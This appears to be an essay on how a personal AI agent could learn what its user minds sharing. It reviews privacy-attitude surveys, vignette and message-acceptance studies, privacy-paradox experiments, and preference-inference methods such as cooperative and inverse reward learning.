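The simplest way to find out what someone minds is to ask once, in general terms. Westin polled Americans for decades, and one of his measures, the Privacy Segmentation Index, asks people whether they agree with three statements. The statements are roughly that consumers have lost all control over how companies use their information, that most businesses handle it properly, and that existing laws and practices protect people well enough. Someone who agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the other two is a "privacy fundamentalist", someone who does the opposite is "unconcerned", and everyone else is a "pragmatist".

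The label "pragmatist" suggests someone who weighs costs and benefits, but the scoring shows only that the person gave mixed answers. American policy relied on people who do weigh costs and benefits. In 2014 the Berkeley scholars Chris Jay Hoofnagle and Jennifer Urban re-examined the classification. Their abstract, in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle & Urban Reexamine Alan Westin's Privacy Classifications of Consumers*, describes a regulatory approach that relies on rational consumers to read privacy policies and choose services that suit their preferences. Westin's groups had long been used as a model to predict those preferences.

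Westin's groups do not predict much. Woodruff, Pihur and colleagues (2014), in *Would a Privacy Fundamentalist Sell Their DNA for $1000*, noted that earlier research found no robust correlation between the groups and what people did or intended to do. Possibly the statements measured how people felt about the consequences of sharing, and people didn't foresee those consequences when they decided. Woodruff and colleagues therefore asked 884 Mechanical Turk workers about consequences as well as intentions. The groups correlated with neither, a result they call an "attitude-consequence gap".

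The participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. Even so, none of Westin's three statements mentions a sister, a landlord or a buyer. If a personal agent asked a new user during set-up how private a person she was, the agent would learn very little from her answer about whether she wanted her landlord to know that she had changed jobs.

### Letting people write their own rules

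A user can also write rules in her own words. In *My Privacy Policy*, Patil, Le Gall and colleagues used a questionnaire to collect free-form rules from 103 people about access to their location. Some wrote special rules for emergencies, which a designer who offered only a menu of contacts and hours might not have thought of. A written rule can also contain exceptions and reasons. Few menus could express a rule like "Don't tell my mother about the scan until I have the results", which covers the data type, the recipient and the terms of the transfer in one sentence.

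But writing takes effort, and the result depends on what the writer thinks of. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, object that free-form methods do not scale. Three of them had earlier built Privi, a tool that used a language model to help people write privacy rules. People still found it hard, mainly because they were largely unaware of the risks and because it was difficult to devise scenarios that made the risks intuitive. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues cite research finding that chatbot users also often have a partial or mistaken idea of how the systems process their data, and may not recognise which details could identify someone.

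The agent also still has to interpret the words, for instance whether "my mother" includes a stepmother.

### Vignettes that change one element at a time

Researchers often use vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary situations, to learn which elements of an information flow matter. In a factorial vignette survey, the researcher lists the elements that could make a difference and writes several values for each. The recipient, for example, might be a doctor, an employer, an advertiser or a friend. A computer combines the values at random, and each respondent rates several of the resulting vignettes. Because the elements vary independently, the researcher can estimate how much the recipient alone raises or lowers the ratings.

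Martin and Shilton (2016) used this approach to study mobile applications. They varied the recipient, the type of information, the application's purpose, and how long the recipient stored the data or how it reused them, and examined how these affected users' privacy expectations. Kirsten Martin and Helen Nissenbaum argue that a survey question that names only a type of data is misleading, because respondents have to imagine a recipient and a purpose. If two people disagree about whether "health information" is sensitive, one may be thinking of a nurse and the other of an insurer.

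The method suits groups better than individuals. If a survey gives each of the five elements of an information flow four possible values, there are 1,024 possible flows. In the simplest model, every value adds or subtracts a fixed amount, which requires a single baseline plus three numbers for each of the five elements, or 16 in all. But the recipient surely matters more for a diagnosis than for a shoe size, and allowing for such interactions takes 9 more numbers for each of the ten pairs of elements, for a total of 106. A thousand respondents can easily provide enough answers to estimate these numbers for the average person. A single user would have to rate at least 106 stories, all of them carefully, before her agent could estimate these numbers for her.

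Vignettes are thus a good way to find out about norms, and a provider could use the results to set defaults. They reveal less about whether a particular user would mind. The sender in a vignette also usually shares either all of the information or none of it, while an agent can often share part of a fact and has to choose how to word it.

### Choosing between messages

Guo and colleagues addressed this problem by showing people finished messages and asking which they would accept. They define a person's privacy boundary as the point at which a disclosure becomes unacceptable to that person. In August 2025 they recruited 169 adults in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and collected 1,650 boundaries.

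Guo and colleagues took 60 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a collection of more than five hundred situations in which someone breaks a norm by sharing information. The sender shares their own information in 20 of the scenarios and somebody else's in the other 40. For each scenario, OpenAI's o3 model wrote nine messages, one for each combination of three levels of detail and three levels of identifiability. It started with the vaguest anonymous message and the most detailed one with a name, then filled in the other two corners of this three-by-three grid, the edges and finally the centre. One of the researchers rated the messages for 15 scenarios without seeing the intended levels, and the ratings matched them almost perfectly.

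In one scenario, a woman who has survived violence by her partner has a new daily routine, and a friend messages a mutual friend about it. The mildest of four versions mentions only that a friend has a healthier routine. The second still leaves out her name but adds that she jogs every morning, names her support group, and mentions her first therapy session. The third gives her name, Emily, but only the general news. The fourth gives her name and all the details.

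Each participant judged about ten scenarios and answered yes or no to each of the nine messages. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six conditions. A participant played the sender, the data subject or the recipient throughout, and was told either that the sender had written the messages or that the sender's AI agent would share them automatically.

#### What people accepted

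Participants rejected all nine messages in 13 per cent of cases, accepted all nine in 15 per cent, and accepted only some in the other 72 per cent. They therefore found at least one message acceptable in 87 per cent of cases, even though every scenario came from a collection of norm violations. One participant, in the role of someone whose friend was passing on news of a recent trauma, accepted the general messages and rejected the detailed ones. An agent would have been wrong either to share the news in full or to refuse to mention it. However, some of the mildest messages reveal almost nothing, so accepting one was a small concession.

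As expected, people accepted fewer messages as the detail increased and the subject became easier to identify. When the information was about somebody else, added detail reduced acceptance most if the subject was anonymous. If the message named the subject, acceptance was already so low that further detail hardly reduced it.

People also differed a great deal. Two participants who judged the same scenario in the same condition gave the same answer for 59 per cent of the messages on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. One participant's answers in two different scenarios matched 64 per cent of the time, so a person's verdict in one situation was a weak guide to their verdict in another. Some of this disagreement may be noise. People might have answered the same scenario differently a week later, but the study can't show whether they would have, because no participant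 judged the same scenario twice.

General attitudes again predicted little. People's need for privacy, as measured on a scale, had no significant effect on overall acceptance. But when a message about someone else named that person, estimated acceptance was 25 per cent among people with a low need for privacy and 15 per cent among those with a high one. For anonymous messages, it was 71 and 72 per cent respectively. Age and attitudes to AI had no significant effect. A profile with a slider from "open" to "private" would therefore have missed most of the variation.

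#### Sender, subject and recipient

The role a participant took had no significant effect on overall acceptance either, but it did affect what bothered people. When senders shared information about themselves, more detail reduced acceptance less among recipients than among senders, with slopes of -0.25 and -0.72 in the log-odds of acceptance. When the information was about somebody else, recipients were more tolerant of names than senders were. Data subjects and senders did not differ in their tolerance of names, which suggests that people who pass on a friend's news are about as cautious with the name as the friend would be. These are averages, though, and a particular friend may be far more cautious.

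#### When an agent did the sharing

When an AI agent did the sharing, participants became warier of messages that identified someone, though they did not reject more messages overall. The clearest example is people's own information. When people shared it themselves, including a name made no significant difference to acceptance, presumably because a friend who gets the message already knows who sent it. When an agent shared the same information, acceptance fell as the message became more identifiable.

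Guo and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis to look for particular messages that people judged differently once an agent was involved. The table gives the change in acceptance in percentage points.

| Role of the participant | Sender's own information | Information about someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Messages with a name: 28 to 30 lower | Messages with a name: 13 to 15 lower. Anonymous messages with moderate or full detail: 14 to 16 higher |
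| Sender | Messages with a name and less than full detail: about 24 lower | No significant change |
| Data subject | Same person as the sender | No significant change |

The largest changes were among recipients, who had not chosen to use an agent and could not have set any rules for it. Why they cared more about names is unclear. They may have felt that a friend should give such news in person, or worried about what the agent had read. The researchers had also highlighted the names and details in every message, which probably made participants pay more attention to them than they would in an ordinary chat. Because the participants were judging prepared messages about invented people, they risked nothing by saying yes.

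Even so, the results count against deriving an agent's rules from how its user already writes. A man who signs his own messages about his divorce might still object if his agent sent the same words with his name in them. Guo and colleagues conclude that boundaries people set for human communication may not transfer to agents, and that an agent choosing what to pass on needs more to go on than a profile of its user, a record of her past disclosures or passive observation. They also argue that the user should not be the sole authority when the information concerns someone else.

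### How declarations fail

The simplest failure is a gap, where no rule covers the case. Some gaps arise because the user didn't think of the situation, and others come from the limits of the tool. In *Oops, I Did it Again*, Egelman, Oates and Krishnamurthi (2011) gave Facebook users realistic tasks that required sharing policies Facebook's settings could not express, and examined whether the users noticed without a prompt. An agent that accepts rules in ordinary language removes most of the limits of a menu, but it makes the user's own oversights harder to spot because, unlike a form, her written instructions have no empty boxes to show that she has left something out.

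A rule can also be broader than its author meant. Matt Robb pressed "Allow Always" with replies to buyers in mind, but the permission also covered his address. An instruction in ordinary words can have the same effect. A woman who writes "you can talk to my family about my health" may be thinking of her husband and daughter, but an agent following her words literally would also answer a cousin she hasn't seen for years who asks how she is. Prohibitions can be too broad as well, though people notice this less. If she writes "never discuss my health" after an embarrassing message to a client, the agent may later take that literally and refuse to tell a restaurant about her nut allergy.

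Rules become outdated because people's lives change and they rarely revisit what they wrote. In *'Surprised, Shocked, Worried'* (2022), a survey of Facebook users, 72 per cent reported configuring their privacy settings, but 40 per cent generally adjusted them only once. Another 11 per cent reported changing them on particular occasions, such as a new privacy policy or a breakup. Egelman and colleagues note that when students graduate and start work, all but the most basic settings become a serious problem for them. For example, a rule that shares photos with friends will also share them with a manager who has since been added as a friend.

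A breakup reminds some people to check their settings, but many changes are more gradual. A colleague becomes a rival, or a user who once joked about her insomnia starts to find it frightening. The rules she set stay the same, and an agent may apply them many times a day without her looking at them again. Expiry dates would help, but she would then have to set her rules again every few months.

The hardest disclosures to prevent come from combining pieces of information that are harmless on their own. A user usually approves types of information one at a time, but a recipient can put together everything he receives. Thirty types of information form 435 pairs, which is more than anyone will review. Suppose a woman is pregnant and hasn't told anyone at work. She lets her agent tell anyone who organises a meal what she can't eat or drink, and tell colleagues when she can't travel. In March her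 manager arranges a team dinner, and the agent asks for no alcohol, raw fish or soft cheese. In April he plans the autumn's client visits, and the agent tells him that she can't travel from September. She approved both rules, but together the two messages could reveal her pregnancy to him.

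## The privacy paradox and what conduct shows

Few users will write enough rules for a personal agent, but all of them leave a record of what they have told people. A woman's sent mail shows whom she told about her divorce and who has her phone number. An agent could infer her preferences from her conduct instead of asking her. If she has told three letting agencies and a mortgage broker her salary, the agent might conclude that she doesn't consider it sensitive.

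Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people choose. Many economists trust choices more, because choosing means giving something up and answering a survey doesn't. But people who say they value privacy highly will often give away personal information for very little, a gap researchers call the privacy paradox. An agent that learned only from conduct would favor revealed preferences over stated ones, so it matters why the gap exists.

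### What people said and what they gave away

*E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001) compared what shoppers said about privacy with what they told Luci, a humanlike shopping bot with 56 questions. In December 2000, 206 people, nearly all of them students, shopped online for a compact camera or a winter jacket in a laboratory at Humboldt University in Berlin. Anyone who bought something spent their own money, with a one-in-ten chance of a 60 per cent discount. Some of Luci's questions were about the product, such as how strong a zoom the shopper wanted, and others were about the shopper, such as how photogenic or conceited they were. In a pilot study, 39 people had rated about a third of the camera questions and two-fifths of the jacket questions as relatively illegitimate. Shoppers could press "no answer" for any question.

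Before shopping, the participants filled in a questionnaire about privacy and signed a privacy statement. The statement given to 88 of them set out their rights under European law. The other 118 signed a harsher one, which said that their data would go to an anonymous entity and that the researchers did not know how it would further use the data. Most of the 171 participants in the final analysis answered a majority of Luci's questions, even highly personal ones, regardless of the concerns they had reported. The harsher statement made no difference to how much they disclosed.

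The researchers had told the shoppers that the search engine would work properly only with truthful answers, and Luci's recommendations depended on their answers. So a student who admitted to being conceited may just have been trying to take part properly.

Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne named the paradox in 2007. *Optional Data Disclosure and the Online Privacy Paradox* (Williams and Nurse, 2018) reports that the three first asked participants how willing they would be to disclose various pieces of information. Several weeks later, market researchers requested the same information, and participants disclosed far more than they had said they would, whatever the type. This is a tighter comparison than the one in Berlin, because the intention and the behaviour concern the same facts. But Williams and Nurse point out that the context, among other things, may have changed between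 the two stages.

Acquisti and Grossklags (2005) used an online survey for *Privacy and Rationality in Individual Decision Making*. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) reports that nearly 90 per cent of respondents said they were moderately or very concerned about privacy. Yet of those who were highly concerned about the collection of details such as their name and address, 87.5 per cent had signed up for a loyalty card using their real details. Of those who particularly feared card fraud and identity theft, only 25.9 per cent used credit alerts. These figures rely on people's own reports of what they did. The percentages alone also don't show whether concern made any difference, since unconcerned people might have signed up for loyalty cards even more often.

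In August 2015 Williams and Nurse stopped 112 people on the streets of London, Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford and offered each a chocolate bar for filling in a questionnaire. Most of them (92 per cent) agreed that privacy was important to them, but over 99 per cent disclosed information they could have withheld, even though the form offered "Prefer Not To Say" for marital status, employer and Twitter handle. The correlation between people's opinions on privacy and the protective habits they reported was 0.02, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one.

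That correlation is less decisive than it looks, because with 112 people the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about -0.17 and 0.2. Almost everyone agreed, so opinions also varied too little for conduct to track them closely. Some of the reported habits were false, since 8 per cent of respondents said they had used PrivBrowse, a privacy tool the researchers had made up. Other studies have found evidence against the paradox. Solove cites a 2017 review by Spyros Kokolakis that lists more than ten of them, from 2008 to 2014.

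### Two prices for the same data

People also put very different prices on the same data depending on whether they are selling or buying. Grossklags and Acquisti (2007) compare this to a classic experiment on what economists call the endowment effect, in which some participants receive a mug and others a pen. Most prefer to keep whichever item they received, and people ask more for a mug they hold than they would offer for someone else's.

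In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein looked for the same effect in privacy choices at a mall near Pittsburgh. Their assistants asked female shoppers to fill in a short survey about spending money, as a pretext for giving them a gift card, and 349 took part. One kind of card was worth $10 and anonymous, while the other was worth $12 but would let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name. Some women received one card and could swap it for the other, and some chose between the two.

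| How the woman met the choice | Ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Received the anonymous card, could swap | 37 of 71 (52.1%) |
| Chose between the two, anonymous card described first | 35 of 83 (42.2%) |
| Chose between the two, identified card described first | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |
| Received the identified card, could swap | 6 of 62 (9.7%) |

Carelessness doesn't explain the results. When a fifth group chose between a $10 identified card and a $12 anonymous one, 95.7 per cent took the anonymous card, which was both worth more and more private.

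Acquisti and colleagues estimated prices from the swaps by assuming that every woman who ended up with anonymity valued it at $2 and that everyone else valued it at nothing. Under those assumptions, women who started with anonymity valued it at $1.04 on average and women who started without it valued it at $0.19, a ratio of 5.47. The average ratio for ordinary private goods is 2.92. The comparison is rough because the assumed $2 cancels out, leaving the percentage of the first group who ended up with anonymity divided by the percentage of the second. The second percentage comes from only six women. If eight had paid for anonymity, the ratio would have been about four.

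In *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, Winegar and Sunstein (2019) found an even wider gap in a survey of 2,416 Americans. The median respondent said they would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would want $80 to give access to it, though the survey didn't require anyone to pay the $5.

These results are a problem for an agent that learns from conduct. An agent that had watched the women at the mall could have classed the same woman as careful or careless with her shopping history, depending on which card an assistant happened to hand her.

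### Conduct as the measure of value

Some scholars still think that conduct is a better guide than surveys to how much people value privacy. Solove quotes several of them, including the law professor James Cooper. They argue that most people say they value privacy in a survey because they don't have to give anything up for it, but when they have to weigh it against money or convenience, they give it up for little in return. They conclude that people don't value privacy much, and that regulators should interfere less with the bargains people make.

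A German experiment supports this view. Alastair Beresford, Dorothea Kübler and Sören Preibusch let people buy DVDs from two otherwise identical online stores. One charged a euro less but asked for a date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for a year of birth and a favourite colour. Three-quarters of participants said they had a very strong interest in data protection, and nearly all bought from the cheaper store. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, adds that participants had no preference between the stores when the prices were equal. This is stronger evidence, because they could have kept their income private without paying more.

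The gift card study is the main difficulty for the argument that choices reveal what privacy is worth, because the women at the mall revealed two different values and both can't be right. Defenders of the argument could reply that almost half of the women who started with anonymity gave it up for $2. That is a fair point about letting university researchers know where one shops, but the same women might still object if their agents told their employers where they shop.

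### Bias and design

Another explanation is that people value privacy but act against their own preferences. Acquisti, in *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification*, attributes this to problems of self-control. A shopper gets her discount today, while the harm from giving away her data may come years later or never, so she gives the discount too much weight.

Companies can also steer her. Solove cites research on "dark patterns", interfaces that push or deceive users into choices they might not make if fully informed. People also make simple mistakes. In one of Joseph Turow's surveys, 75 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other websites and companies. Someone who believes this and enters her address hasn't decided to let advertisers have it.

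This explanation assumes that people have genuine preferences that their conduct fails to reflect, but researchers might not find a fixed preference even if they removed every distortion. Survey answers depend on wording, and Solove quotes Acquisti, Laura Brandimarte and George Loewenstein as saying that people are likely to be unsure of their own privacy preferences. At the mall, 42.2 per cent of women chose the anonymous card when they heard about it first and 26.7 per cent when they heard about it second, although the difference was only marginally significant. It's hard to see which order would have revealed their real preferences.

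### General concern and particular risks

Solove denies that there is a paradox. In surveys people usually report a general attitude to privacy, while in experiments they decide whether to take a particular risk with particular information. A woman can care a great deal about privacy and still think a shop is unlikely to do anything harmful with her date of birth.

Solove imagines a woman who tells an online bookshop the name of her favourite book for a $1 discount. Her choice shows only that telling this shop at this time seemed safe enough for a dollar. It does not show that she values her privacy, her personal data, or even this one fact at $1. If the book were highly critical of her employer and the answer would go to her boss, she would probably refuse. Regulation can reduce such risks, and so lower the price people ask. The German shoppers who told a store their monthly income could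 rely on strong European data protection law.

Some conduct that looks careless makes sense as a judgement of risk. Solove describes research by Zeynep Tufekci on social media profiles, where many people listed their religion, politics, romantic status and sexual orientation. Men's odds of listing a phone number were three times women's. Most lists of sensitive data would rank sexual orientation well above a phone number, but a woman who wants to avoid unwanted calls has good reason to be more careful with her number.

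Solove's argument works well against surveys that ask how concerned people are about "online privacy", but less well for Norberg's participants, who said which particular facts they would disclose and then disclosed more. It also doesn't easily explain why the Berlin shoppers disclosed just as much after signing a statement that an unknown party would get their data, though they may not have fully understood it. The argument may also explain too much, since one can describe almost any disclosure afterwards as a risk that seemed small at the time.

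### Uncertainty about later use

Cofone argues that people's conduct can look inconsistent because they don't know what will happen to their data. The argument depends on how people discount the future. Suppose a woman would rather have $100 now than $150 in a year, but would rather have $150 in fifteen months than $100 in three months, even though the extra wait is a year in both cases. The usual explanation is temptation, because only the first offer includes money she can have immediately.

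Uncertainty can produce the same pattern. In an invented example, the person promising the money is equally likely to be financially sound and certain to pay, or shaky, with an 80 per cent chance of going bankrupt in any year. A promise of $150 in a year then has a 60 per cent chance of being paid and is worth $90 on average, so $100 now is better. If both payments are delayed by three months, the $100 is worth about $83 and the $150 about $85, so she should choose the $150.

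The two explanations lead to different choices after three months. If the payer is still in business then, he is more likely to be sound, and the $150 due a year later is now worth about $102, so she has no reason to change her mind. A woman prone to temptation would switch to the $100, because she could now have it at once.

With personal data, people don't know the chance of harm. Ten minutes spent on privacy settings are a certain loss, while the harm they might prevent is vague and distant. Cofone thinks people can reasonably give such a harm little weight. But a more cautious person might respond to the same uncertainty by sharing nothing.

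### Paying to decide early or late

People who expect to be tempted should want precommitment, a way of binding themselves in advance, like a gambler who leaves his credit cards at home. People who expect to learn more about a risk should want flexibility, so that they can decide later. Cofone set up an online field experiment to see which one people would pay for, precommitment or flexibility.

The 357 participants, all in the United States, answered a short survey and could then choose a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink. They could choose immediately or wait about a week for an email with more details about the website. The vouchers would arrive at the same time either way. In one group, waiting cost $1, so the vouchers were worth $4 and $6. In another, choosing immediately cost $1. In the control group, neither option cost anything.

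| Group | Private voucher now | Published details now | Decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 30 (25.2%) | 63 (52.9%) | 26 (21.8%) |
| Waiting cost $1 (118) | 24 (20.3%) | 77 (65.3%) | 17 (14.4%) |
| Choosing now cost $1 (120) | 12 (10.0%) | 35 (29.2%) | 73 (60.8%) |

Ten per cent of participants (12 people) paid $1 to lock in the private voucher, which Cofone interprets as guarding against temptation. Slightly more, 14.4 per cent (17 people), paid $1 to wait for information, but the difference could easily be chance. Cofone therefore relies more on how the charges changed people's choices. When choosing at once cost $1, the share who waited rose from 21.8 to 60.8 per cent. When waiting cost $1 instead, the share fell only from 21.8 to 14.4 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant. Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than precommitment,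 and that uncertainty is the main reason they discount future privacy.

The design is clever, but the results support this conclusion only weakly. When choosing at once cost $1, many of the 73 people who waited may have done so just to save the dollar. Few people waited even when it was free, so the share who waited had much more room to rise than to fall. More people gave up a dollar to choose at once (47) than to wait (17). Cofone counts only 12 of the 47 as precommitting to privacy, because the other 35 agreed to publish their details. Those 35 may just have wanted to get it over with.

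The stakes were also low. The website would publish only a name and a favourite drink, and the vouchers were still a week away when the email arrived, so participants had little temptation to resist. Cofone acknowledges the small numbers. The experiment also doesn't rule out that people are tempted to use an app, which then collects data in ways they don't understand. Someone with a personal agent seems closer to this position, since they want an errand done and have little interest in disclosing anything for its own sake.

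Ignorance may explain part of the gap between people's privacy concerns and their behavior, but effort and cost seem to matter too. Williams and Nurse found that 25 cybersecurity researchers reported more protective habits than the public did. But Solove describes a 2019 study by Susanne Barth and colleagues in which participants with technical backgrounds were still unwilling to spend time or money on protecting their privacy.

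### Reading a log of past disclosures

Suppose an agent finds an email in which its user told a letting agency her salary, her employer's name and that she had separated from her husband. If conduct shows what people value, the agent can mark all three facts as not sensitive and give them to others who ask. If bias and design distort conduct, she may have filled in the agency's form in a hurry, or the form may have required those details. On Solove's view, she thought this agency was unlikely to harm her, which doesn't show what she would tell a neighbour. On Cofone's view, she may not have known how long the agency would keep the information or who else would see it, and she might decide differently now.

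The email doesn't show what alternatives she had. If every agency in the city asked the same questions, she could have refused only by giving up on a flat. Solove argues more generally that it is nearly impossible to live a modern life without sharing data, so sharing it reveals little about how much people value privacy. The log also omits the messages she decided not to write. Forty emails to her sister about her health and none to her manager could mean that she is hiding it from him, or that it never came up.

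An agent also adds to the log it learns from. If Muse gave Matt Robb's address to fifty buyers under one standing permission, the log would contain fifty disclosures he hadn't made himself, and a system that learned from them would grow more confident each time. Acquisti and colleagues suggest a similar effect in people. Those who feel they have little privacy value it less and accept offers for their data more readily, which may leave them feeling they have even less. An agent can partly avoid this by recording who sent each message and learning only from the ones its user wrote.

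Past disclosures can still help an agent predict what someone will want to share. Solove warns against generalising from one decision even to a nearly identical one at another time, because people often make these decisions quickly. That seems right for a form someone filled in once. But if a man has sent his bank statement to his accountant every month for three years and seen what the accountant does with it, his agent can reasonably predict that he'll want to send the next one. This doesn't show that he doesn't mind who else sees his bank statements. He may also still want to be asked, since, as Solove observes, people can value having a choice about their data even if they choose to trade it away.

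### Deletions, edits and refusals

What people withhold can be better evidence of what they consider sensitive than what they share. Discounts, required fields, haste and ignorance of the consequences mostly push people towards disclosure, so someone who withholds information despite them probably has a reason. The six women at the mall who gave up $2 to exchange an identified card for an anonymous one very likely cared about anonymity. We can be less sure about the 37 who kept the anonymous card they started with, because they didn't have to do anything to keep it. An agent should likewise give more weight to a refusal when disclosing would have been easy.

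An edit can also show how much detail a person is willing to share. Suppose a woman writes to her manager that she has chemotherapy on Thursday, then deletes the sentence and writes that she has an appointment. The same afternoon, she tells her sister about the chemotherapy. Her agent could learn that she wants her manager to know she'll be away but not why. A general preference for privacy can't explain the edit, because she shared the same fact with her sister that day.

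People sometimes withdraw information they have shared, by deleting a post or asking a company to erase their records. Cofone defends a legal right to erasure by arguing that people learn about the risks only after they have disclosed something, and should be able to revise the decision. An agent could apply the same reasoning to its log by letting a later deletion outweigh the earlier disclosure. If a user takes down a post about her insomnia, the agent shouldn't cite the post as evidence that she is happy to discuss it.

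An agent could misread all of these signs. The woman may have cut the word "chemotherapy" because she wanted a shorter email, and people delete posts because of spelling mistakes. The signs are also rarer than ordinary messages, so an agent would need a long record to find many. To collect them, it would have to watch her drafts and keep the sentences she removed. She might well mind that more than anything the agent could learn from it, since the agent would then hold everything she had decided not to tell people.

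## Inferring preferences that were never stated

If a user deletes the word "chemotherapy" from an email, her agent has to judge how much the deletion shows about what she minds sharing. AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what people want, have studied the general version of this problem since about 2000. They usually assume that a person has a reward function, which gives every outcome a number that is higher the more she likes it. The system can't observe these numbers, so it has to infer them from what she does.

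For a personal agent, the outcomes that a reward function scores include information flows. A woman's reward function might give +2 to a courier learning her address and −5 to her landlord learning that she has lost her job. She has never written either number down and probably couldn't if asked.

### Watching and teaching

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from a record of someone's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The original form of the inverse method assumes that whatever the person did was the best available way of getting what she wanted.

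*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in building a helpful machine that learns what people want by watching them. The first is that a robot that watches its owner every morning may start wanting coffee itself, when it should only learn that she wants it. Designers can fix this by giving the robot the permanent aim of serving her reward function, whatever that turns out to be. The second flaw is harder to fix. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher because she doesn't stop to explain the steps or show where she keeps the spare supplies, and a robot that only watches can't ask her.

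Their alternative is the assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a set of parameters, θ, that represent what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior, a probability for each possible value of θ. At each step, both act and see what the other did, and the robot updates its beliefs about θ. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the robot learns θ, so the human has a reason to teach it.

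In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. On her own, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that assumed she was acting only for herself would infer that she prefers paperclips, without knowing by how much, and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each. Those are worth 50 to her, 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips, which outweighs the 0.04 she gave up on her own two items.

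A user wrote her old emails to get a flat or comfort a friend, and she didn't choose her words to teach a machine that would read them years later. An agent that learns only from this archive is a passive observer, even if it could have asked her about her preferences.

### From a choice to a preference

People don't always choose what is best for them, so most of this work assumes that they are noisily rational. In the standard version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person chooses option c is

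P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and the sum runs over every option c′ that she could have chosen, including c. β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always chooses the best. If one of two options is worth one unit more than the other, she picks it 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 95 per cent of the time at β = 3. In this model, she makes large mistakes much less often than small ones.

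The machine then applies Bayes' rule. For each candidate reward function, it multiplies the prior probability by the probability that someone with that reward function would have made the observed choice, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same formula covers many kinds of behaviour, including some that don't look like choices. A researcher has to specify which options the person was choosing from, and what each option would have meant for the robot's conduct. Someone who switches a robot off, for instance, could have let it carry on, so she must have preferred its stopping to whatever it was about to do. Applied to a personal agent, the scheme might look like this:

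| What the user does | What she could have done instead | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two draft messages | Picked the other | She prefers this flow |
| Removes the street number from a draft | Left it in, or made some other change | She wants this recipient to have less detail |
| Stops the agent while it is writing | Let it finish | She would rather send nothing than that message |
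| Writes "don't tell my landlord about my job" | Written any other instruction | The agent may still write to him about the boiler |

The last row depends on what she didn't say. An agent could obey the instruction by never writing to the landlord, but if she had wanted that, she would presumably have said so. Jeon and colleagues make the same point about a robot that is told "Do not go into the water" and stands still.

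If signals such as a correction, an instruction and a refusal are independent once the reward function is fixed, the machine can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. People also choose which kind of signal to give, which Jeon and colleagues call a "meta-choice". After the failed keyboard sale, Matt Robb could have edited the template that contained his address, but he disconnected Muse from most of his apps, which suggests he objected to more than the line with his address.

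It suggests this only if he knew he could edit the template. Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine that can't observe the set of options may get it wrong, and then draw worse conclusions about the reward. This is a serious weakness for an agent that reads old mail. If a letting agency's form required the user's salary but the agent assumes she could have left the field blank, the formula will treat her answer as strong evidence that she didn't mind sharing it.

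### Instructions as evidence

The same framework treats explicit instructions as evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Alice has thought only about dirt and grass, but the robot later comes to lava. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

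Inverse reward design infers the true reward function from the written one and the setting it was written for. It assumes that Alice probably wrote something that works well in the setting she had in mind. On grass and dirt, a function that penalises lava and one that ignores it would produce the same behaviour, so the robot can't tell from what she wrote which one she intended. If it also plans cautiously, this uncertainty leads it to go around the lava. In simulated grid worlds, this approach did substantially better than taking the written reward literally.

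Robb's template fits this analysis well. When he put his address in it, he was presumably thinking of ordinary buyers who would come while he was at home. A seller who was also willing to give his address to a late-night visitor while he was out might have written the same template. An agent that used inverse reward design could have recognised that the template wasn't written for a late pickup and checked with him first.

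But it would have had to guess which cases Robb had in mind, whereas the robot in the experiments knew its training environment. Treating instructions as evidence can also weaken them. An agent might weigh "stop giving out my address" against fifty earlier sales and conclude that he didn't quite mean it. Inverse reward design gives less protection to a user who meant exactly what he said than to one who forgot to mention something.

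### Preferences in the state of the world

People also leave evidence of their preferences in how they arrange things. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Nobody has told the robot to avoid the vase, but someone has been walking around the room for some time without breaking it, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it.

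Their algorithm takes a single snapshot of the room, considers the pasts that could have led to it, and looks for the reward function that makes the snapshot most probable. In small simulated environments, the robot avoided the vase, and it harvested apples after seeing a basket with two apples in it. The method needed hand-coded features and full knowledge of how the environment worked. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced much of this with learned models and reproduced a skill in a simulated robot from one snapshot.

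A user's accounts contain similar evidence. Her public profile may leave out her home town, or her shared calendar may say "appointment" every second Thursday while all her other entries give details. She probably left out these details deliberately, and neither omission appears in a log of what she has told people.

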